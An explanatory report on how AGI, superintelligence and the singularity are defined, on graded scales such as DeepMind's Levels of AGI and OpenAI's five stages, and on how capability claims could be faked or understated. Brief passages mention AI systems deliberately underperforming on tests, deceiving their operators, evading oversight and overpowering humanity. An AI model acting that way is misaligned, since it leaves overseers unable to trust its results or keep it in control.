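# Levels of AI and AGI, and whether a superintelligent singularity could be faked

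## What do AGI, superintelligence and singularity mean, and what would faking one involve?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a general system that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A singularity, in the sense most relevant to AI, is the outcome of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. Several companies say they intend to build AGI, and some researchers expect superintelligence and a singularity to follow fairly quickly.

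Whether someone could fake a singularity depends a good deal on what "AGI", "superintelligence" and "singularity" mean, and people use these terms loosely. It is also unclear how anyone would recognize AGI or a singularity, because a machine can hold a fluent conversation or do very well on an exam without being generally intelligent, and a graph can climb steeply for reasons unrelated to machines designing better machines.

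### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one task, or a clearly bounded set of tasks, however well it performs them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess, so it was very strong narrow AI. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in the same class.

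The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which Mark Gubrud (1997) worried that self-replicating factories and thinking machines might set off an arms race. Gubrud defined an AGI as a system that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can take over in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples include organizing a mine and planning a battle. Such a system need not be conscious, Gubrud added.

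A few years later, others coined the name independently, and it spread from there. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin around 2002 about attempts to build AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel conceded that this title would have annoyed people, since narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

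In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said the term "AGI" appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone else's work.

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, gives the usual definition of AGI today, a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It doesn't specify which people, which tasks or how many, and writers differ widely on these points. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. METR also lists a purely financial threshold of $100 billion in profits. *Keep the Future Human* defines "full" AGI as a system that performs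 roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no human can do.

Some psychologists, including Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, reject the whole idea. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Gopnik argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Goertzel partly agrees, since every real system handles some kinds of problems better than others. The objection weakens the idea of intelligence as a single quantity more than it weakens a definition based on how many tasks a system can do. A system could match people on most tasks even if it had no single ability that could be called "general intelligence".

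In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *Keep the Future Human* sets a different standard, a system that outperforms the combined expertise of humanity. No such system exists yet. AlphaFold beats every biologist at predicting protein structures, but it is not superintelligent because it has no breadth. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms, so a reader of that article would take any announcement of AGI to mean superintelligence, which is far more than AGI.

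### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value, as when dividing by zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958. Technology, he suggested, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as before. Later writers developed this idea in at least three ways.

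In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period when accelerating technological change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argues that exponential growth is easy to overlook at first, using the example of lily pads that double every few days on a lake. While they cover less than 1 percent of the water, the owner sees nothing to worry about and goes on holiday. A few weeks later the lake is full, because seven doublings multiply the covered area by 128. Kurzweil thinks technology in general grows this way. In a later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he predicts that people will merge with AI around 2045, but he also calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and does not expect any rate of change to become infinite.

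In *Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), who brought the term "singularity" into wide use, describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where people must discard their old models of the world. Part of his evidence was that authors who tried to write realistic stories about the future kept running into "an opaque wall", and the wall was getting closer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the strong form of the reasoning: to know where Deep Blue will move, you must play chess at its level, so nobody can predict what a smarter-than-human mind will do.

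That claim seems too strong. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next chess move can still predict with some confidence who will win. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* made a similar point: even if people are like ants to such minds, they might still draw some simple conclusions about how those minds will behave.

The intelligence explosion is the oldest of the three ideas in its modern form. The statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the original machine the last invention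 that people need ever make, but many quotations leave out his condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Writers often combine all three ideas. Gubrud's 1997 paper does so in one sentence, which describes an explosion of intelligence, an essentially infinite pace of progress and a horizon that nobody can see past. Yudkowsky objects that the strong versions of the three ideas conflict, although the modest versions support one another. For example, extending today's smooth growth in computing power to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human minds will neither speed up that growth nor make the future unpredictable.

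Chalmers treats Good's mechanism as the core sense of "singularity", whether or not anything goes to infinity, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on. This sense is preferable in practice because it specifies a cause that an investigator can look for. The horizon sense depends partly on the forecasters, and a failed forecast looks much the same whether a superhuman mind caused it or the forecaster was just bad at the job. The accelerating-change sense describes a curve and leaves the cause open.

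### What a system does and how it does it

These definitions reflect an older argument about whether intelligence lies in what a system does (its capability) or in how it does it (the process, including whether it understands anything). The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Kurzweil used the term for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, which is one reason Goertzel avoided it.

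Most people who try to measure AI favour definitions based on capability. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) reviewed nine well-known definitions of AGI or something close to it, and concluded that a definition should cover capabilities, not processes. Their reason is mostly practical, since researchers can measure what a machine does but have no agreed method for finding out whether it is conscious. They also point out that Gubrud's definition combines a process criterion, rivalling the brain in complexity, with a capability criterion, running a factory.

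Chalmers makes the same choice for a different reason. Systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious, so for the purposes of the argument Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. Dispositions include what a system would do with questions nobody has asked it yet, so capability in this sense is more than a record of past successes.

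Muehlhauser (2012) adds a condition, defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals efficiently across many domains. By this definition, two machines can reach the same result but differ in intelligence because one used far more resources.

Whether a superintelligence counts as real therefore depends on whether people judge it by its capability or by its process. Judged by capability, a machine that reliably does everything a superintelligence could do is a superintelligence. A fake would have to fail somewhere, whether on a new question, without its helpers, or in a field outside the demonstration. For someone who cares about process, even a machine that never fails could be an imitation. The definitions of AGI and superintelligence above are based on capability, so most ways to fake either one rely on a gap between what people have seen a system do and what it can do.

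### Three claims in one

*The singularity* (Chalmers, 2012), a reply to critics, defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Someone who announces that this has happened is claiming that a system has certain abilities, that these abilities are general and are the system's own, and that progress is now driving further progress. Each of these claims could be false even if the evidence seems to support it.

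A model can seem more able than it is if the questions and answers of a test were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Such a model could get a top mark on a bar exam by giving correct answers, yet it may have very little legal ability, and a fresh set of questions could show this. Mitchell complained to Scientific American that popular tests of this kind cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that can learn and adapt. This matters even to people who don't care whether machines understand the law, because memorised answers do not carry over to a new client's case.

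The abilities could also be real but come from somewhere other than the machine. In 1993 Vinge guessed that a person with a Ph.D. and a good computer workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test in existence. If the person were hidden, the workstation would seem to be a genius. Some services use human intelligence openly, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay. Morris and colleagues classify it as "General Non-AI" because a customer can send it almost any task and get a sensible result, but the intelligence belongs to the workers. A machine can also seem more general than it is without a hidden person. Deep Blue chose its own moves, but a viewer who knew only that it had beaten Kasparov might have thought it could do much more than play chess.

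The claim about progress is probably the easiest to get wrong, because the usual evidence is a rising curve and curves rise for many reasons. Kurzweil's plot of how much computation a dollar could buy from 1939 to 2023 is a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. Kurzweil estimates that the trend goes back at least to the 1880s. AI did not exist for most of that time, so it cannot have driven the trend then. Kurzweil does say that each advance makes the next one easier to design, which is a kind of feedback loop, but for most of the period human engineers made those advances, using better and better tools. In an intelligence explosion, AI has to make the improvements. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three feedback loops where this could happen, in AI software, chip technology and chip production, and suggests that the software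 loop will probably be automated first. The curve alone does not show whether people or AI are making the improvements, so someone who wants to know whether an explosion has begun would have to examine those loops.

Running the same mind faster does not make it smarter, though people sometimes confuse speed with intelligence. Human-level AIs could, for example, design faster computer chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, all the doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because in principle either could happen without the other. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running on very fast hardware would produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog thoughts.

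A real superintelligence could also exist without a singularity. People might build one slowly and by hand, and it might then never design a successor, because it was not inclined to or because someone prevented it. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters".

### Fraud, error and concealment

It helps to call evidence of an ability or a trend "fake" whenever the ability or trend is absent, and then to ask how the evidence came about. This meaning is broader than the usual one because false evidence often arises without anyone intending to deceive.

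In deliberate fraud somebody knows the truth and hides it, while in honest error everyone believes the result. A company commits fraud if it has a person type a chatbot's replies and tells investors that the software wrote them. The researchers in the bar exam example, by contrast, may have published their score in good faith, not knowing that the questions were in the training data. If their company later finds the leaked questions and keeps advertising the score, the error becomes fraud, even though the model hasn't changed. A fresh exam exposes the weakness whatever the motive. But motive matters a great deal when a checker asks for the training data, because an honest team will hand it over and a dishonest one may hand over a doctored copy.

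A system can also show less ability than it has, which is the reverse of a fake. Its developer might release only a weakened version, or the system might deliberately do badly on tests. Vinge imagined an unintentional version, in which the system that triggers the singularity surprises even its makers, who had only been adjusting a few settings on models that had so far seemed "catatonic". If the strongest systems are hidden, AI could already be improving AI while every published score still looks ordinary.

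## How do graded scales classify AI systems?

A definition of AGI with a single threshold only separates systems that are AGI from those that aren't. It can't describe a chatbot that writes decent essays but makes mistakes in arithmetic, or show how much closer to AGI this year's model is than last year's. Several groups have therefore proposed graded scales. Probably the most influential is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first posted in 2023 and revised as recently as September 2025.

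### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The scale rests on six principles, including the preference for capabilities over processes and the principle that generality and performance both matter. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs, because they could discuss a wide range of topics in many languages and learn tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues answer that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is general but does not perform well enough.

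The scale covers only cognitive tasks, not physical ones, so an AGI would not need a robot body. This rules out one well-known test, in which the machine has to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. An AGI would still need metacognitive abilities, which concern its own learning and thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. Nobody can prepare a system in advance for everything people might want from it, so a system without these abilities could not be very general.

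A system is also rated on what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. A machine that could do a lawyer's job still has that ability if the law forbids it to practice. The tests should use tasks that people value in real life (researchers call this ecological validity), even when those are harder to score than a multiple-choice exam. The last principle is that a definition should describe the path to AGI as well as the endpoint, which is the reason for having levels.

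The principles about potential and about realistic tasks can conflict. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They add that it may be only "Competent" in practice, since most users don't know how to write the prompts that get the best pictures. Its level therefore depends on whether potential or ordinary use counts. The "Expert" rating is also looser than the scale's own rule, which compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, not with people in general, most of whom can't draw well.

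The scale has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at that level.

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Does not apply | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
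| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

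The chatbots' level 1 rating dates from September 2023, when Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were "Competent" at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only "Emerging" at most, including mathematics and anything that depends on getting facts right. The 2025 revision renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but did not reassess the chatbots, so it is not much of a guide to where the models of late 2026 belong.

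"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. To rate a system's English writing, for example, testers would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 uses unskilled people as the comparison instead, so it covers a very wide range of ability. A system that reached the 49th percentile of skilled translators, programmers and accountants would still be "Emerging", the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023.

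Level 0 is also odd because classifying a system there requires knowing what is inside it, which fits poorly with the principle of ignoring processes. A calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than anyone alive, so its performance alone would put it at level 5, but it is at level 0 because it isn't AI. Mechanical Turk is at level 0 for the same reason, since human workers do the tasks. A customer who saw only the finished work, and didn't know about the workers, might well rate it as a "Competent AGI".

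### How many tasks are "most"?

To reach a level, a general system must meet the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks or what share of them is enough. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, because people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Elsewhere, they write that passing the majority of a suitable benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) would be enough for practical purposes.

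The difference between "a majority" and "a very high percentage" is large. A hypothetical system does ten tasks and scores at these percentiles of skilled adults: 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 70, 55, 40, 20 and 10. If "most" requires n tasks, the system's nth-best score determines its level.

| Tasks that must meet the threshold | Deciding score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 90 | Expert |
| 6 of 10 | 70 | Competent |
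| 7 of 10 | 55 | Competent |
| 8 of 10 | 40 | Emerging |

If "most" means over half, the system must meet a level's threshold on six tasks, which makes it "Competent". If it means 80 percent, the system must do so on eight, and the eighth score is only 40, so it falls to "Emerging" (assuming it at least matches an unskilled person on those tasks). Someone who reads "most" generously as "at least half" could even call the same system "Expert".

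The 80 percent rule also means that some improvements don't change a system's rating. The developer could raise the five best scores until the system beat every human at those tasks, and it would still be "Emerging". Raising the 40 to a 50 would make it "Competent". The ten scores average 67, which looks "Competent", but an average lets a very good result in one field make up for a very bad one in another.

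The choice of tasks affects a system's rating as much as the cutoff does. The invented system reaches the 50th percentile on seven of ten tasks. Suppose one of the seven is programming, and the testers replace it with six tasks, one for each of six programming languages. If the system reaches the 50th percentile on all six, it passes 12 of 15 tasks, which is exactly 80 percent, and its rating rises to "Competent" even though its abilities haven't changed.

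Morris and colleagues know that any fixed list has this kind of problem, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, though they have not built one. They suggest that testers can show a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached the level is harder, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. At some point, though, the failures that testers haven't found would be too unusual to matter much.

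### A separate scale for autonomy

A very capable system might do nothing until someone asks it a question, and a fairly stupid one might run unattended for years. Morris and colleagues therefore grade autonomy separately, on another scale from 0 to 5:

- At level 0, a person does everything.
- At level 1, AI is a tool that takes over small chores, such as checking grammar, while a person stays in full control.
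- At level 2, it is a consultant. It does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only on request.
- At level 3, it is a collaborator, and person and machine set goals and divide the work as equals.
- At level 4, it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives feedback or does some of the sub-tasks.
- At level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose among the levels. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, a driving instructor would want one that couldn't drive itself. Narrow systems generally need to perform better than general ones to fill the same role. For example, an "Expert" narrow system and an "Emerging" general one would probably both make useful consultants. The general system can do this at a lower level because general systems tend to perform above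 their overall level on some tasks.

The forecast for level 5 may already be out of date. Morris and colleagues give autonomous personal assistants as their example, mark them as not yet possible, and expect them to need an "Exceptional" AGI or a superintelligence. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a video in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court. This looks a lot like a personal assistant, although OpenAI made the video and chose its contents. Level 5 also requires the agent to do what people want without constant supervision and to know when to consult them. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. A model might therefore have the skill for level 5 before anyone has good grounds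 to trust it at that level.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's own scale is much shorter. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), the company presented it to employees in July 2024 and planned to share it with investors. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the five stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
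2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of an organization.

TechCentral and The Edge Singapore both carried Bloomberg's report. According to TechCentral, a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. According to The Edge Singapore, an agent can spend several days acting for a user, and OpenAI regarded the scale as a work in progress.

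OpenAI's stages are different kinds of activity, whereas the DeepMind levels are amounts of ability, and the stages may not have to come in this order. AlphaFold aids invention, which is stage 4, but it can't hold a conversation, which is stage 1. A bakery does the work of an organization without employing anyone with a doctorate. Perhaps OpenAI meant only that its own language models would probably develop in this order. That is a reasonable forecast, but it would make the scale a company's roadmap, with little application to AI in general.

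The wording is also loose. One account describes Stage 4 as AI that can "aid in invention", which a search engine can do, while another describes it as AI that can come up with innovations, which is much harder. None of the five tiers that Fortune (2024) describes is called AGI, so people outside the company can't easily tell which of them would count. Axios suspected that AI companies were just replacing one set of vague terms with another. That seems fair for "human-level problem-solving", which is about as hard to define as AGI, but less fair for "several days", which can be measured. Axios also wrote that neither OpenAI's scale nor DeepMind's mentions autonomy, but DeepMind has a separate scale for it.

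OpenAI seems to have stopped placing its models on the scale. In July 2024, its leaders told staff that the company was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. The last clear public placement appears to be from that September, when chief executive Sam Altman said that the reasoning model o1 was taking the company to the beginning of stage 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024).

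Since then, the company's leaders have described progress in other terms. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) summarises an August 2026 interview with TIME in which Altman said he expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model to invent new things in a significant way. This sounds like stage 4, but the article does not mention the stages. In the same interview, the research chief Mark Chen said OpenAI was about 80 percent of the way to AGI. Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. Axios reported that when Astra came out a week later, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, again without mentioning a stage.

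OpenAI now also has dated milestones for automating its own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reports that it has reached the first, an "automated research intern", and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This differs from stage 3, where the agent itself works for several days. An AI might need only an hour for a task that would take a person days, and an agent might run for a week and accomplish very little.

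Going by the published wording alone, OpenAI's models probably belong at stage 3 and meet the weaker version of stage 4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that such models can operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Astra also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Stage 5 is still a forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes Pachocki as expecting "a whole research lab in a data center", which might one day do the work of entire corporations, with people still in charge and setting goals.

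Even stage 3 depends on the term "agent", which has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic's definition refers to language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. A system that calls a calculator, one that pursues a long plan and one that adapts over time may all be called agents. Lassiter and Bent prefer to rate a system separately on five dimensions: how it interacts with its environment, how it learns, how autonomous it is, how it pursues goals, and how consistent it stays over time.

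### Degrees of generality

The DeepMind table has five grades of AI performance but only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. They propose five grades, above a zero for systems that can't do any task:

- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game.
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
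- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks.

The objection is partly right. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which allows for degrees, but their table doesn't show those degrees. For example, a Waymo self-driving car and the Go program AlphaGo would both go in the "narrow" column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1 and the car at G.2, because driving combines many related tasks.

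The finer scale gives ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same grade, G.3, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly the stronger system. The next grade, G.4, requires a majority of all human cognitive domains. The scale also sets no performance threshold. An agent must "master" a task or "operate successfully" in a domain, so its grade depends on how those terms are defined. If the invented system's ten tasks are treated as ten domains, it gets G.4 when success means reaching the 50th percentile, which it does in seven domains, but only G.3 when success means reaching the 90th, which it does in five, short of a majority.

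Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's generality, its autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its efficacy, which is how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. The result is a profile of four numbers. The Waymo car scores above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but below it on generality, so neither is simply more advanced. A profile can also change while the underlying model stays the same. For example, a chatbot can do far more in the world if a developer connects it to a web browser and a payment system.

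### Four phases, from below-human to superintelligent

A scheme for policymakers splits AGI into four phases. Below-human AGI can do many kinds of tasks but on average does them worse than people, as early chatbots did. Human-level AGI can do a wide range of the valuable work that people do, though not necessarily all. Moderately superhuman AGI regularly does things that no known person could have done. Superintelligent AGI is capable enough to win a struggle for power against humanity.

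This scheme has some advantages over a table of percentiles. Its phases have blurry edges, which is probably realistic, and they make it easier to discuss how long each stage might last. People who expect a "fast takeoff", for instance, think the moderately superhuman phase will be short, leaving society little time between AI that matches people and AI that can overpower them.

But the standard changes between phases, from average ability to feats that no person could match, and finally to the outcome of a conflict. Nobody could run that last test safely, and the result would depend on more than intelligence. A system that controlled power stations and factories might have a better chance of defeating humanity than a more intelligent one on a single disconnected computer.

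The top phase is also much higher than DeepMind's level 5. A general system has to outperform every individual person across a wide range of tasks to reach level 5, but it has to outperform all people combined to count as superintelligent in the four-phase scheme. The same system could therefore be a superintelligence on DeepMind's scale and only moderately superhuman on the four-phase one. Other scales divide the range above human level differently.

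### The comparison with self-driving cars

Almost everyone who proposes levels of AI mentions the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) levels of driving automation. Morris and colleagues cite them as a standard that clarified discussion of policy and progress. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise them, the driver does everything at level 0 and has help from a single automated system at level 1. At level 2, the car combines several automated functions but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5, it needs no driver anywhere.

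The SAE levels mostly describe how driving is divided between the person and the car, not how well the car drives. A level 4 car could drive worse than the average person, and a level 2 car could be very good at staying in its lane. The closest match in AI is therefore a scale of autonomy, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to make one. Morris and colleagues estimate that a level 5 self-driving car would be a level 4 or 5 narrow AI on their scale, so even the highest level of driving automation would not make a car any kind of AGI.

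The analogy does work for the step from level 4 to level 5, because a car that can drive only in certain cities or in good weather becomes more general when it learns to drive everywhere. But driving is one activity, and engineers broadly agree on what it involves. They can list the kinds of road, weather and junction a car must handle, but there is no such list for "most cognitive tasks".

The driving levels also have practical consequences. A person in the car must be ready to take over at level 3, but not at level 4. Nothing comparable changes when an AI system moves from the 89th to the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The autonomy scales are more useful in this respect because they describe what a person still has to do.

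### What a single level assumes

One advantage of a graded scale over a single threshold is that it can turn an argument about whether AGI exists into one about which level someone means. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging AGI", several well-known academic definitions at "Competent AGI", and the definition in OpenAI's charter at about "Exceptional AGI". Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is an AGI may therefore agree on everything it can do.

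Levels also let governments prepare for different risks at different times. An "Expert AGI" would probably displace many workers but make fewer of the basic mistakes that weaker systems make. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks mainly at the two highest levels, where a system might deceive the people who run it. With a single threshold, governments might be tempted to treat every system below it as safe.

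A single level is most informative when abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do fairly well on others, but AI systems often have a jagged profile, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it. Suppose a second system scores at the 55th percentile on all ten tasks. Under the 80 percent rule, it is "Competent", while the invented system is only "Emerging". Yet the invented system is better at six of the ten tasks, ties on one and loses on three, so an employer who needed those six tasks would choose it despite its lower level.

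Morris and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that developers publish each model's mixture of levels along with its overall level. They also point out that the order in which a system gains abilities can matter for safety. A system that became very good at chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning might be dangerous even if its overall level were still "Emerging".

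## How do the systems of late 2026 score against human abilities?

Anyone who wants to call a system "human-level" has to choose which people to compare it with, what to test, and how to combine the results. Some researchers start from psychologists' theories of human abilities, others test how efficiently a system learns something new, and others give it paid work and check the result.

### A psychometric score

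For over a century psychologists have given people sets of mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges the abilities they identified in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's.

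They test ten domains, each worth 10 percent of a total "AGI Score", and a system needs 100 percent to count as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
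| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
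| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the only point for adaptation, which covers games where the player must guess an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. People grade the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two graders could give the same model different scores.

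Of the 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, 10 points came from vision and hearing and 13 from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-4, as Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, could not process images or sound. Part of the rise therefore reflects the ability to handle new kinds of input, so the totals alone don't show that GPT-5 is twice as intelligent as GPT-4.

The human baseline is also higher than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues say 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or musical judgment. Visual processing is worth ten points, so a blind professor could score at most 90 percent, yet nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence. A score below 100 is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't generally intelligent, though good evidence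 that it lacks some ability most people have.

CHC theory doesn't settle every choice in the AGI definition. One list of the theory's broad abilities has sixteen entries, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and the definition leaves out six, mostly to do with smell, touch and movement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the weights, the rule for adding up the domains and the conditions for testing memory are all left to whoever applies the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say other weights could be reasonable.

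The conditions for testing memory probably affect the score most. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage because it couldn't retain new experiences from one day to the next. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each task, or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as a substitute for a memory that builds up over weeks. A more lenient grader might accept a good set of saved notes, since people also keep diaries. That decision could raise the total from 90 to 100 for a model that was perfect at everything else.

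The project's website gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but apparently none for the models of 2026. GPT-5, which scored 57 percent, is more than a year old. The best current models would very likely score higher, especially on reasoning, but GPT-5 already had seven out of ten points for reasoning, so gains there could add at most three points to its total.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

A more recent framework from Google DeepMind gives no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and the executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

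This list is as long as Hendrycks and colleagues' but emphasizes quite different abilities. General knowledge is a whole domain in the AGI Score but only part of memory here. Speed is worth ten points in the AGI Score, while Burnell and colleagues want testers to report it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Social cognition is its own faculty here, whereas the AGI Score spreads social skills over knowledge, vision and reasoning.

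The proposed test has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks vary in format and difficulty and are kept private so that nobody can train on them, and an independent party audits them. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

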